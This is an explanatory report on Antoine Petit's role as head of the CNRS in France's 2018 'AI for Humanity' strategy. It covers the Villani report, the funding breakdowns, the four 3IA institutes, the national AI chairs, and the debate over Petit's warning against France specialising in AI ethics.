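# Antoine Petit and the CNRS in France's 2018 national AI strategy

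## What was the 2018 AI strategy, and where did Petit and the CNRS stand when it began?

Antoine Petit is a French computer scientist who headed the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), France's largest public research body, from January 2018 to February 2026. On 29 March 2018, President Emmanuel Macron announced a national strategy for artificial intelligence under the English name "AI for Humanity". He promised 1.5 billion euros of public money over his five-year term, a small network of new research institutes and grants to attract leading researchers. The plan drew on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. Macron chose Inria, the national research institute for computer science and applied mathematics, to coordinate the research part. Petit had run Inria until he moved to the CNRS. He said the CNRS's range of disciplines suited it to AI research,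 and he warned France against specialising in AI ethics while others did business.

### The CNRS, Inria and the joint research unit

The CNRS was founded in 1939 and employs researchers in nearly every discipline, from particle physics to the humanities. When deputies in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, questioned the candidate to succeed Petit, their rapporteur said the CNRS had nearly 35,000 staff, an annual budget of four billion euros and more than 1,000 research units (*Compte rendu n° 84*, 2026). Ten national institutes, one for each broad field, oversee the units.

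More than 800 of the units are joint research units (UMR), which the CNRS runs with a university, an engineering school or another research body. Each partner contributes staff and resources, so colleagues who share an office may have different employers. In 1991 Petit joined the Laboratory for Computer Science, a joint unit of the CNRS and Université Paris-Sud, on secondment. The units vary in size. The CNRS has 19 units in nuclear and particle physics, with about 89 permanent staff each, and 279 in the humanities and social sciences, with about 11 CNRS staff each.

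Joint units complicate any attempt to measure the CNRS's part in a national programme, because when a researcher in one wins a grant, the CNRS and the university can both count it as theirs. A speaker who presented a later report on research coordination to the Assemblée nationale complained that universities and national research bodies each keep their own strategy despite the joint units.

Inria covers a much narrower range of subjects than the CNRS. Its researchers work in computer science and applied mathematics, and it puts more weight on getting results into companies. The CNRS also has computer scientists, many of them in joint units, so the two bodies overlap in the field where most AI research takes place. Unlike Inria, the CNRS has chemists, biologists, physicists, linguists and sociologists.

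### Petit's path between the two

Petit earned a doctorate in computer science at Université Paris-Diderot in 1985, after a teaching degree in mathematics, according to the biography that the CNRS (2022) published on his reappointment. His field was formal methods, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. He worked on real-time parallel systems, where several processes run at once and have to meet deadlines. Such systems are hard to test because events can happen in too many orders to try them all. According to CIFAR's profile *Antoine Petit*, he relied mostly on transition systems, which are models that describe a system as a set of states and the moves allowed between them. A researcher can then try to prove that no sequence of moves reaches a forbidden state. None of this work is machine learning, and Petit came to AI policy as a computer scientist and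 research manager.

Petit's management career began in November 2001, when he joined the research ministry as deputy director in charge of mathematics and information technology. In early 2004 he moved to the CNRS, where he was scientific director of the information science department and then director for the South West. He joined Inria in August 2006 as head of its Paris-Rocquencourt centre, became deputy chief executive in 2010 and took over the institute in October 2014. Macron named him head of the CNRS on 24 January 2018, on the proposal of the research minister, Frédérique Vidal, and renewed the appointment on 9 February 2022. Petit's second term ended on 8 February 2026, and the post was still vacant that June, when deputies held a hearing with the proposed successor, the physicist Thierry Dauxois.

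He also sits on the International Scientific Advisory Committee of Canada's national AI strategy. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, manages the strategy's funds. Villani held up the Canadian programme as an example.

### What Villani found wrong, and what he proposed

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave Villani his mission on 8 September 2017. It ended on 8 March 2018, two months later than first planned. Petit was still running Inria for more than four of the mission's six months. The core team had six members, none of them from the CNRS. Four came from the Conseil national du numérique, an advisory council on digital policy, and one was a defence engineer. The sixth, Marc Schoenauer, a research director at Inria, was the only one from a research body.

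The resulting report, Villani (2018), covers topics from data and jobs to ecology and weapons, and one of its six parts is on research. Villani placed France in the very top international ranks for mathematics and AI. He supported this mostly with examples: the Japanese industry ministry's choice of the French programming language Prolog for its big computing programme in the 1980s, and the prominence of Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of neural networks working in the United States. He also cited a study by the Chinese company Tencent that left France out of its ranking of the countries best placed in AI. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), a press dossier from that November, gives firmer evidence. It counts more than 5,000 AI researchers in over 250 French teams, with 64 grants from the European Research Council. But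 these figures only measure the size of French AI research. A year later, Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated the strategy across ministries, admitted that he couldn't yet tell whether France ranked fifth, sixth, seventh or eighth in the world (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019).

Villani was more worried about keeping researchers than about their quality. Facebook and Google were opening or expanding laboratories in Paris and hiring from the public sector. A starting public researcher, after eight years of higher education, earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage, and Villani wanted early-career salaries at least doubled. Researchers were also spending more and more of their time applying for funding, and the national funding agency, the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), approved around 12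 per cent of applications. Master's programmes were turning away brilliant students because their classrooms were full.

Villani's structural complaint was that expertise was scattered among universities, schools and national bodies, of which he listed the CNRS, Inria and the atomic energy commission (CEA) first. The English edition, AI for Humanity's *Setting Up a Nationwide Multidisciplinary Network of AI Research Institutes*, describes the CNRS as "arguably the most involved in fundamental research". Inria's work ranged from basic research to transfer into industry, and the CEA had expanded from nuclear applications to become a major digital player. Villani thought French research had weak links between disciplines and between academic research and industry. He left open whether the scattering caused this weakness, and offered no evidence that would settle the question.

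He argued that having good computer scientists in one place and good chemists or doctors in another doesn't produce joint research. Specialists from other sciences bring AI researchers original problems, and solving those problems advances both fields, but only once each side has learnt enough of the other's trade, which takes more than a few shared seminars. By this reasoning, the CNRS, which already employed nearly all the specialists, still needed a way to get them to work together.

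Villani's remedy was a network of four to six interdisciplinary institutes of artificial intelligence, or 3IA institutes, spread across the country. Canada was the example: with 36 million people, its federal government had put 125 million Canadian dollars into a strategy built around institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. He worked the French version out in some detail:

- Full-time fellows would receive a good salary and money for a team of doctoral students and postdocs. Associate fellows would keep their existing post and join part-time.
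- Researchers would teach one or two modules a year. Companies would pay to join, at rates that small firms could afford.
- Each institute would choose a few fields of application already strong in its area, and the network as a whole would avoid duplication.
- An independent international jury would choose the institutes through an open call. Funding would last at least seven years and be renewable.

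Existing universities, schools or research bodies would lead the projects, to avoid adding another layer to French research. The CNRS could in principle lead one, but Villani thought it natural for at least one university or school to take part, because the projects involved teaching. He wanted research to cover more than deep learning, and he singled out proving programs correct, Petit's old speciality, as a French strength that AI researchers should draw on.

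### The announcement and the 1.5 billion euros

Macron presented the strategy at the Collège de France in Paris, at the end of a day of talks and debates that the college's newsletter covered in *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019). He adopted the institutes, in "four or five places in France", and added individual chairs, which are grants that let a named researcher build a team. He wanted to double the number of students trained in AI and let public researchers spend half their time on a private project, up from a fifth. Outside research, he promised to open up public data and proposed an international expert body on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. *Strategy on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, mentions 500 million euros of private funding on top of the public 1.5 billion.

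The 1.5 billion euros of public money covers much more than research. At the September 2019 hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale, Pailhès told parliamentarians that about 700 million euros was for research, about 400 million for the armed forces and defence, and about 290 million for the economy. The remainder, originally a tenth of the total, was for public services, including health. He described the 1.5 billion as *additional* funding that came with the strategy, for 2018 to 2022. It therefore excludes the salaries that the CNRS, Inria and the universities were already paying their AI researchers, as well as the ANR's ordinary project funding.

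For the research part, the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche published its own table in November 2018, in millions of euros:

| Item | Total | French State |
|---|---|---|
| Network of 3IA institutes | 300 | 200 |
| Attracting and supporting talent | 80 | 70 |
| Cooperation, including with Germany | 115 | 115 |
| Computing | 198 | 115 |
| Research with companies | 130 | 65 |
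| "Grand challenges" in innovation | 200 | 100 |
| **Total** | **1,023** | **665** |

The ministry advertised this as a research budget of one billion euros, but only about two thirds was State money. The rest was to come from companies, the European Commission and other partners. Elsewhere in the dossier, the ministry gave the institutes' dedicated funding as 100 million euros and expected co-funding from public establishments and industry to bring the total to 300 million. The 200 million in the table's State column therefore probably includes what universities and research bodies would contribute from their own budgets. The "grand challenges" count as research in this table but as economic policy in Pailhès's breakdown, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

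### Inria coordinates

Villani had asked for a single national structure to link the institutes, handle their contracts and intellectual property, and answer enquiries from abroad. Without naming a candidate, he asked who could be better qualified than a research institute whose mission was "scientific excellence in the service of technology transfer and of society". Those were the exact words of Inria's slogan. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Antoine Petit* (2018) shows that Petit had used the slogan to sum up his strategy at Inria during his confirmation hearing in January.

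A week after Macron's speech, Villani told parliamentarians that the report had hinted at Inria as coordinator and that the government had now chosen it explicitly. He added that Inria would not run the whole system, because the new institutes were meant to bring in every kind of research organisation, public and private (Assemblée nationale, *Présentation, ouverte à la presse, par M. Cédric Villani*, 2018). He had asked for a coordinator with administrative skill and a culture of technology transfer, but not breadth of disciplines, which he expected each institute to find locally.

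The November dossier from the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche set out Inria's duties. Inria would propose actions and coordinate the bodies that carried them out, lead the network of institutes, advise on the science, and help prepare the call for chairs with the ANR. It had to set up a dedicated programme office and a strategic committee of the national research bodies concerned, and report every year to a committee of ministers. In its 2023 evaluation, Hcéres, the State's evaluator of research bodies, credited Inria with carrying out its national coordination duties in digital research and AI. Inria still described that role as a major one in its annual report for 2024.

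The CNRS, which Petit had by then led for ten months, appears by name only twice in the ministry's dossier. It signed a cooperation agreement with Singapore, together with Inria and the medical research institute INSERM. More substantially, the national computing operator GENCI was to install an AI supercomputer at IDRIS, the CNRS's computing centre on the Saclay plateau south of Paris, with more than a thousand graphics processors and a capacity above ten petaflops, or ten million billion operations a second. The machine was named after Jean Zay, one of the CNRS's founders. The government's *Nouvelle phase de la stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle* (2021) listed it among the main results of the strategy's first phase, alongside the institutes, chairs and doctoral programmes.

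Apart from the computer, the dossier gave the CNRS no programme to run. As a national research body active in AI, it could expect a place on Inria's strategic committee, and perhaps a share of the 25 million euros set aside for engineers to help researchers use large datasets and algorithms. Otherwise it could take part in the strategy only through the joint units, whose members could join bids for institutes and apply for chairs. By the time the dossier came out, the ministry had shortlisted four institute projects, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse.

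## What did Petit say about AI, and how well do his arguments hold?

Petit made his case for the CNRS's range of disciplines on 16 January 2018, when the culture and education committee of the Assemblée nationale questioned him about his nomination. He was still running Inria, and the Villani report was ten weeks away. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 22* (2018), he named artificial intelligence only once, in a long list of subjects on which he wanted the CNRS to inform politicians and the public. The list also included climate change, renewable energy, food, personalised medicine, vaccines and radicalisation. He said they all called for several disciplines to work together.

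### The case for breadth

Together with the rest of his opening statement, the remark amounts to this argument:

1. The CNRS is the only French research body with teams in nearly every major field.
2. AI is one of the subjects that need several fields at once.
3. The CNRS therefore has major expertise to offer on AI, and its range should make it "the champion of interdisciplinarity" in general.

Petit didn't say that the CNRS should lead French AI research, although his argument suggests it. He called the CNRS the flagship of French research and, in many fields, the natural body to coordinate France's lobbying in Brussels. But when deputies asked how he would work with other institutes, he proposed that the big research bodies and the universities meet to decide which of them should steer which unit. He thought quarrels between French institutions were a waste of time, since nobody at Stanford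 or MIT cared about them. None of this conflicts with Inria later coordinating the AI strategy.

The first step of Petit's argument holds if the CNRS is compared only with other national research bodies. It is weaker when universities are included, because some of them also cover most disciplines. For example, a sociologist and a computer scientist in two joint units of the same university already share an institution besides the CNRS.

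Villani agreed with the second step, telling parliamentarians that the subject would need experts from both the hard and the human sciences (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018). Petit returned to the idea years later, describing AI as the point where all disciplines meet when the CNRS, Inria and the CEA launched PEPR IA, their joint programme for basic AI research.

But the need for other disciplines depends on the kind of AI work. Predicting how a molecule behaves takes both an AI specialist and a chemist who can judge whether the prediction makes sense. Training a large general-purpose model mostly takes computer scientists, engineers, data and a lot of computing power. So the CNRS's range of disciplines gives it good reason to expect success in applying AI to other sciences, but doesn't help it much in competing with Google.

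### Many disciplines under one roof

Petit himself conceded the main weakness, telling the deputies that the CNRS ought to have been the champion of interdisciplinarity but that this was "not quite the case". He credited his predecessor, Alain Fuchs, with great progress since 2010, when Fuchs set up a mission for projects that cut across the institutes. He also wanted the CNRS to act as one national body with a single policy, not as a federation of more or less independent institutes working in isolation.

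His remedy was fixed-term teams, in which researchers from different joint units would work together on a problem while keeping their place in their home unit. When a deputy asked about the idea, Petit gave the example of biologists and mathematicians. Nobody would ask either group to move into the other's unit, so the CNRS should create a temporary team of both. The joint unit would remain the basic cell of the organisation.

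A temporary team is a sensible way to reduce one risk to researchers. They depend on their own discipline for promotion and reputation, and a permanent move to a mixed laboratory can damage both. The drawback is that the team may break up just as its members have learnt enough about each other's field, which Villani thought took specialists a long time.

Other obstacles arose between institutions that already shared a laboratory, and had nothing to do with disciplines. Petit gave the example of a joint unit of the CNRS, a university and an engineering school that wins a large contract with a company. If the State judges each of the three by the value of the contracts it manages, they will fight over who manages this one. A deputy passed on a complaint from a university vice-president, whose engineer had trouble compiling publication statistics because he lacked a login for the CNRS's system.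 Petit agreed that such stories reflected reality.

The committee backed his nomination by 37 votes to none, with one abstention. The CNRS's magazine introduced him in its winter issue, where he said that researchers had to show decision-makers that science was everywhere and indispensable (CNRS's *Le Journal*, 2018). In the autumn, in a long interview with CNRS's *Le Journal* (2018) mostly about jobs, money and research integrity, he presented 80|PRIME, a call for projects across disciplines that would open in 2019, the CNRS's eightieth year. A new round of doctoral hiring accompanied it, because the CNRS had for some time been unable to afford doctoral students from its own budget. He hoped that foreign universities, local authorities and foundations would contribute.

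The money came from the CNRS's reserves, of which about 80 million euros was free to spend. At the January hearing, Petit had guessed that an audit might release a few tens of millions over three or four years, and he did find the funds. But he admitted that he couldn't use them for lasting expenses, because they could be spent only once.

80|PRIME shows that Petit acted on his own diagnosis. It also confirms that the disciplines weren't mixing enough on their own, since the CNRS had to pay them to do so. Comparing joint publications between, say, computer scientists and biologists at the CNRS with those at a university or at Inria and its partners would help show whether breadth gave the CNRS an advantage in AI. Petit offered no such figures at the hearing. Villani's plan offered a rival solution to the same problem, as he expected each AI institute to bring disciplines together from nearby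 employers. If that worked, it wouldn't matter much whether one body employed everybody.

### The warning about ethics

On 29 March 2018, hours before Macron announced the strategy, Petit appeared on stage at the Collège de France conference with Sam Altman, co-founder of the American AI company OpenAI, to discuss global competition in AI. The session was in the economic policy part of the day, just before one in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, and the French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, discussed how to create AI champions. Cassard lists the session but doesn't report what Petit and Altman said, so Petit's best-known remark on AI comes from later accounts of the day.

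Accounts of Petit's remarks differ in wording. The fullest version is in French, in Opinions Libres' *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, a review of the report by the technology blogger Olivier Ezratty. In translation, Petit warned against becoming "the specialists in ethics" while the Chinese and the Americans became specialists in business. He added that nobody should pretend ethical values were the same everywhere, because if they were, there would be more democracy on the planet. The audience applauded loudly.

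An English version in the online magazine European Scientist is close to this but has Petit deny that there is a "global level playing field" of ethical values, which obscures his point that values differ. *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018* (Besse, Garivier and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides for a talk, quotes him more mildly as saying that France should be careful not to become a specialist in AI ethics while the United States and China did business. All the versions contrast ethics with business, so the gist is reliable even if the exact wording isn't.

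Petit's remark about democracy has a serious point. Some French companies hoped that ethics would help them sell. The start-up Snips, for instance, welcomed the Villani report by saying that Europe would stand out through ethical AI that respects privacy. That would only work abroad if customers there wanted the same thing, which Petit doubted. The GDPR, the European data protection law that came into force that May, is a partial counterargument. It also applies to foreign companies that handle Europeans' data, so Europe can influence their conduct without sharing their values. But changing how Google behaves in France doesn't create a French competitor.

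Petit saw value in work on ethics. In January he had listed TransAlgo, Inria's platform for research on the transparency of algorithms, among the institute's achievements, and praised the CNRS for setting up an ethics committee as early as 1994. He also wanted scientists and citizens to debate where repairing the human body ends and enhancing it begins. His objection in March was to France making ethics its speciality and leaving the rest to others.

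### Was Villani's report really about ethics?

The report's chapter on ethics is quite practical. As Besse and colleagues summarised it, Villani wanted audits of algorithms for bias and discrimination, more research on explaining their decisions, and ethics training for the people who build them, because the law moves too slowly. He proposed a "discrimination impact assessment" modelled on existing privacy checks. He also wanted protection for groups, since data law mostly protects individuals. The chapter deals with policing, lethal weapons and the prediction of court decisions, and calls for an advisory committee.

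Besse and colleagues questioned whether Villani knew the research on fair learning, which tries to build algorithms that don't disadvantage a group, and on disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. They also asked whether it was all naive, and put Petit's sentence directly under that question.

Ezratty took the warning as support for a broader attack on the report. He argued in Opinions Libres that it focused mainly on ethics and had a major gap in industrial policy. He wrote that ethics can help sell a product but is seldom the reason people buy it. Consumers get the benefits first and the ethical problems come later, as with Google and Facebook. By his count, 113 of the report's 135 proposals concerned using AI in France rather than selling it worldwide. He thought France might end up with neither ethics nor industry, because French people would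 keep using products from companies with other priorities.

This last point is Ezratty's best, but Villani had made much the same point himself. At the Collège de France, he spoke of deciding which values to write into algorithms, and in April he told parliamentarians that France must not become a second-rank player on which others impose their technology. The first and longest part of his report was on economic and data policy, and ethics came fifth. He differed from his critics on how to compete. *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), a summary, sets out the view that France and Europe wouldn't necessarily need a "European Google" to find their place, but would have to invent their own model.

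The budget doesn't suggest a country specialising in ethics either, since the breakdown of the 1.5 billion euros that parliamentarians heard in 2019 had no separate item for it. Petit's warning fits the English slogan, "AI for Humanity", more closely.

### Can one work out AI ethics without building AI?

The economist Philippe Silberzahn shared Petit's worry and went further. In a passage that European Scientist quoted, he argued that France, by treating AI mainly as an ethical matter, had condemned itself to watching others develop it. He also argued that the report made it impossible to think properly about the ethics of AI, because "we can only think by doing" and people who don't build the systems will reason without practical experience of them.

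Petit has a point about where knowledge comes from. Many problems appear only when someone tries to make a system work on real data, and the company that owns the system can inspect things that outsiders can't. If French researchers never trained large models, they would depend on American companies to tell them what goes wrong inside the models.

However, the argument fails as a general rule. Cathy O'Neil, an American mathematician who spoke at the same conference about biased data and faulty algorithms, became known for a book about harmful algorithms that other people had built. Someone who didn't write a hiring program can still test it for discrimination by feeding it applications and comparing the results. Much of what Villani classed as ethics is also technical work. Developing a method for explaining a neural network's decisions is AI research, so the choice between ethics and building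 is partly a false one. Silberzahn's argument works best against committees and charters that involve no researchers.

### The warning in 2026

By December 2026, American companies had the strongest publicly available AI models, and Chinese companies had the strongest models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and others can use them to run the model themselves. Petit had named the right two countries, but this was not hard to predict in 2018. The week after the conference, Villani told parliamentarians that the world battle for AI seemed to be between the United States and China.

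The outcome fits Petit's worry but doesn't show that attention to ethics held France back. France already faced other obstacles when he spoke, and would have faced them even if it had never mentioned ethics. Villani estimated that the United States had invested tens of billions of dollars more in AI hardware than all of Europe. European Scientist compared France's 1.5 billion euros with 13 billion from China between 2016 and 2019, and 15 billion dollars promised by the Chinese company Alibaba alone. Ezratty thought that leading the digital world required a large, uniform home market, and that France was too small and Europe too fragmented to provide one.

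The case against binding law is stronger than the case against talk of ethics. *European Scientist* asked how Europe could join a race that depends on huge collections of data while passing the GDPR, which restricts them. Villani answered that people will share more data if they trust the system to protect them. The GDPR could plausibly both restrict data collection and encourage sharing, but nobody in the 2018 debate had figures showing which effect was larger.

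Petit did not discuss AI safety or regulation at the January hearing or in his reported remarks from the conference. He came closest in January, when a deputy asked about false news and he warned that anyone could fake an image or a soundtrack and attribute any nonsense to anybody. He said Inria could trace false news to its origin, although this took some time. He also found it dreadful that French teenagers got no real education in digital technology, and thought the CNRS was especially suited to help because of its many disciplines.

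### Pay and shared posts

Petit's argument about pay covered all researchers, not only those in AI. He told the deputies that a new researcher with a doctorate and one or two postdocs could expect at most 2,500 euros gross a month, and might earn double in a neighbouring country. The first figure agrees with Villani's estimate of 1.7 times the minimum wage, since the minimum wage was then just under 1,500 euros gross. The second is harder to check because Petit didn't name the country. He added that young researchers in the Paris region needed their parents' guarantee to rent a flat.

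Petit also gave some evidence against his own case. More than half of Inria's recruits each year were not French, and the CNRS still attracted researchers from all over the world. They came for the scientific environment, he said, and nobody would do good research alone in the middle of nowhere, even for a million euros a month. He didn't mind French researchers leaving as long as others arrived. The laboratories could therefore still recruit despite low pay. Ezratty noted that nobody had good figures for the brain drain.

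In AI, though, researchers could leave public research without leaving Paris. Villani said that DeepMind, Fujitsu, Samsung and IBM had all announced new or larger research operations in France around the day of his report, and that his fellow researchers feared these laboratories would absorb them. A good scientific environment is less of an advantage for the CNRS when a nearby company offers one too, with a much higher salary. Petit also told CNRS readers that autumn that the organisation would replace everyone who retired but not everyone who left for other reasons, so a researcher who went to Google might not be replaced. He had asked the ministry to take up the question of pay, without dogma or taboo. According to Ezratty, the government was already reluctant to open that question because of the trouble it might cause.

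Petit's other answer was the shared post, in which a researcher works part-time for a university and part-time for a company. Such posts were common in the United States and rare in France. He responded to concerns about who would own the results by saying that if the Americans had solved this, the French should manage it too. Yann LeCun, whom the conference programme listed under both Facebook and New York University, was a good example. That evening, Macron promised to let public researchers spend half their time on a private project, a step in the direction Petit had asked for.

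A shared post lets a company top up a salary that the State won't raise, so the university keeps a teacher it would otherwise lose. But the top-up goes only to people companies want. At an organisation as broad as the CNRS, it would help a machine-learning specialist far more than a medieval historian. That would widen the gap between the disciplines Petit wanted to bring together.

Shared posts are also hard to reconcile with his warning about business. Petit said that French academics often found it easier to work with foreign companies than with French ones, although there were exceptions and things were changing. At Inria he had signed partnerships with Facebook, Samsung and Fujitsu, as well as the French companies Orange and Safran. If the company in a shared post is Facebook, France keeps half of the researcher's time and the other half goes to one of the American competitors he was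 worried about.

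## How were the institutes, chairs and doctoral places created, and what was the CNRS's share?

The strategy's research budget funded teams for selected researchers, either inside a regional institute or through a national competition. It also funded more doctoral students, but not the general pay rise that Petit wanted. The ANR ran the competitions, and international juries judged the bids.

### How the State chose four sites

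The ANR published its call for institutes on 25 July 2018 and closed it on 28 September, which left candidates two months, one of them August. They had ten pages to make their case. They also had to attach the CVs of leading researchers who promised to apply for a chair, and letters from companies that meant to contribute. The conditions are in the ANR's *Instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle* (2018). An institute had to:

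- be strong in core AI (machine learning, automated reasoning), in the fields that build on it (robotics, computer vision, language processing) and in applications;
- work on at least one national priority, such as health, transport, the environment, defence or public administration;
- at least double the number of students it trained in AI;
- have companies committed to 20 per cent of its budget from the start, and aim for a third within three years;
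- bring its teams together on one campus by a stated date.

The CNRS could have led a bid, as it could have under Villani's plan. The jury compared candidates on the range of AI topics they covered, the coherence of their strategy, the number of researchers of international standing, their publications, and whether the plans and promised money were realistic.

Aude Billard, a roboticist at the Swiss university EPFL, chaired the 13-member jury. None of its members worked for a French institution. They included Michael Jordan and Stuart Russell from Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li from Stanford. Two members had posts at Microsoft and Facebook, which were backing the Paris bid, but the ANR's code of ethics required jurors to follow its rules on conflicts of interest.

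The jury's ranking went to a committee of State representatives, and the prime minister made the final choice. On 6 November 2018 the government shortlisted Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse. They submitted full projects in February 2019, and in April the jury recommended all four, with advice on the themes each should favour, so the shortlist had in effect decided the competition. The research minister, Frédérique Vidal, and the junior minister for digital technology, Cédric O, announced the result on 24 April. In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, suggested that the jury had paid too little attention to the strength of the institutions behind the projects, and that this may be why Université Paris-Saclay was not selected.

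### A third from the State

The State would pay at most a third of an institute's budget. Public partners had to contribute at least another third, and companies the rest. By the time of the announcement, the 100 million euros of State money had become 75 million for an initial four years, or at least 225 million including the other contributions, according to the French government's *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d'Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019). Villani had asked for at least seven years of funding.

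Not all of the 225 million was new cash. Public partners could count loaned equipment and assigned staff towards their third, including the working time of researchers the CNRS already employed. Part of the State's money funded chairs, and the rest was a capped top-up paid after companies had contributed. An institute that lost a corporate partner could therefore lose public money as well.

At the end of 2021, the Nice institute had a forecast budget of 51.5 million euros. Companies were supposed to contribute a third of this, or about 17 million, but their contracts with the institute provided for 14.5 million, according to an Assemblée nationale document.

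The table's sources are the CNRS for the lead bodies and scientific directors, the government's announcement for the fields, and the Cour des comptes for the number of chairs.

| Institute | Lead body | Main fields | Chairs | Scientific director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE (Paris) | Inria | Health, transport, environment | 48 | Jean Ponce |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur (Nice) | Université Côte d'Azur | Health, regional development | 47 | Nicholas Ayache |
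| MIAI (Grenoble) | Université Grenoble Alpes | Health, environment, energy | 31 | Éric Gaussier |
| ANITI (Toulouse) | Université fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées | Transport, environment, health | 24 | Nicholas Asher |

The CNRS was a partner in all four institutes but led none of them. Three of the four directors worked in joint units involving the CNRS, but only Asher was a CNRS researcher. Gaussier was a university professor, and Ponce and Ayache came from Inria.

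MIAI had the widest technical range. Its researchers worked on both software and hardware, including brain-inspired chips that store and process data in the same place. By December 2019 it had more than 60 industrial partners. Gaussier described a programme in which computer scientists and mathematicians worked with seismologists, doctors, sociologists, lawyers and philosophers.

### PRAIRIE

PRAIRIE (PaRis Artificial Intelligence Research InstitutE) is older than the call. The CNRS, Inria and PSL University, which groups several Paris institutions, announced it in March 2018 with 11 companies, according to the carmaker Groupe PSA (2018), which was one of them. The others included the car-parts makers Faurecia and Valeo, the French advertising company Criteo, and the American companies Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

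The CNRS thus became a partner of these four companies in the same month that Petit gave his warning about ethics and business. PRAIRIE's founders intended to publish their basic research freely, so the companies couldn't keep the results to themselves. The companies instead gained early contact with the researchers and their students.

By the time the jury chose PRAIRIE, the Institut Pasteur and Université de Paris had joined the founders and strengthened the bid in biology and medicine. Petit attended the inauguration on 2 October 2019 with Alain Fuchs, his predecessor at the CNRS and by then president of PSL, and Bruno Sportisse, by then head of Inria. The institute opened with 36 chairs and nine posts for younger researchers, and its 16 companies included DeepMind, Pfizer and Uber (PRAIRIE (2019)).

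PRAIRIE's directors described its first results in *Bulletin No 113* (2021) of AfIA, the French association for AI. Researchers had founded three start-ups, including Sonio, which helps doctors with ultrasound scans during pregnancy. Its software suggests which anomaly to look for next, so that the doctor can reach a diagnosis or reassure the patient sooner. It chooses among about 2,000 anomalies and signs that may point to some 300 diseases. In transport, PRAIRIE ran a working group led by researchers from industry, who valued it as a rare chance in the car business to work together without competing.

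### ANITI and its 100 million euros

ANITI had a target budget of 100 million euros over four years, and its funding shows how much the model depended on local politics. The Occitanie region was to provide 24 million and the Toulouse metropolitan authority 4 million. The remaining 72 million was to come from universities and research bodies, about thirty companies and the State's investment programme (ANITI's *Artificial & Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute*). If the State's 75 million had been split equally, each institute would have received just under 19 million, so the region may well have contributed more than the central government. Here too, some of the support came in kind, such as engineers lent by companies to the research teams.

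ANITI is based in Toulouse, where aircraft are built, and it specialised in AI for systems that need certification. A neural network may work well in tests, but nobody can guarantee how it will behave in flight. ANITI therefore worked on "hybrid AI", which combines learning from data with logical reasoning.

One of its methods for explaining a decision works like this:

1. Researchers translate a trained model into a set of logical formulas.
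2. They take one input and the model's prediction for it.
3. They search for a minimal set of facts about the input from which the prediction follows by proof.

As long as those facts hold, changing the rest of the input can't change the prediction. For several types of model, the ANITI researchers showed that the search takes polynomial time, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This work is close to Petit's old field, formal methods.

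João Marques-Silva, one of the chair holders behind this work, came from the University of Lisbon, and the CNRS then hired him permanently. The strategy was meant to bring about such recruitments, but they were uncommon. Only about twelve of the 150 chair holders in the four institutes, or 8 per cent, were international.

### How a chair works

Chair holders keep their existing employer, give half or all of their working time to the institute, and must teach. In return, they get money for doctoral students, postdocs and technical support. The institute proposes a candidate, and the international jury must approve the choice.

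At an Assemblée nationale hearing in September 2019, Pailhès, the strategy's coordinator, said a chair was worth 250,000 to one million euros. He said the most famous researchers in the United States or Canada could get 5 to 20 million. The French chairs were therefore better suited to supporting researchers already working in France than to attracting famous ones from abroad.

Researchers outside the four institutes could apply for chairs through a separate ANR call. *Research and teaching chairs in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) invited applications between 30 April and 5 July 2019 for about 40 chairs nationwide, each in an existing laboratory. The ANR received 173 applications. Machine learning was the most common keyword, and health was the most common field of application, with 30 projects. Eleven projects concerned ethics or responsibility. Only a quarter of the promised co-funding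 came from companies, according to the October newsletter of the Programme National de Recherche en IA (2019), the research programme that Inria coordinated.

A jury of 30 experts from 13 countries reviewed the bids, and the ANR named 40 winners on 12 December 2019. The success rate was 23 per cent, nearly twice the 12 per cent that Villani had found in the ANR's calls. The defence ministry's innovation agency co-funded four of the chairs. The number of chairs later rose to 43, and the ANR put 600,000 euros into each over four years, according to its *Artificial intelligence, a priority development*.

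### What 27 out of 40 means

By the CNRS's own count, joint units involving the CNRS hosted 27 of the 40 national chairs, or 67.5 per cent. If the total is taken as 43, the share would be between 63 and 70 per cent, depending on where the three additional holders worked.

The CNRS did not necessarily employ two thirds of the winners. IRISA, a computer science laboratory in Rennes, is a joint unit of the CNRS, Inria, the local university and two engineering and teaching schools. Of its four chair holders, two were Inria researchers, one was a lecturer at Université de Bretagne Sud, and only one, the roboticist Paolo Robuffo Giordano, worked for the CNRS (IRISA, 2020). If other units had a similar mix, the CNRS employed far fewer than 27 of the winners, though one laboratory is too small a sample for an estimate.

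The partners' counts of chairs also overlap. Sorbonne University's *Research and teaching chairs in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) presents three winning projects as the university's own. One of the three winners, Laurence Devillers, worked at LIMSI, a CNRS laboratory, and the other two at LIP6, which Sorbonne University runs jointly with the CNRS. The ENS de Lyon's *ANR IA Chairs* (2019) claims two more. Each institution has a fair reason to count these chairs, but adding up their announcements would give a total of more than 40.

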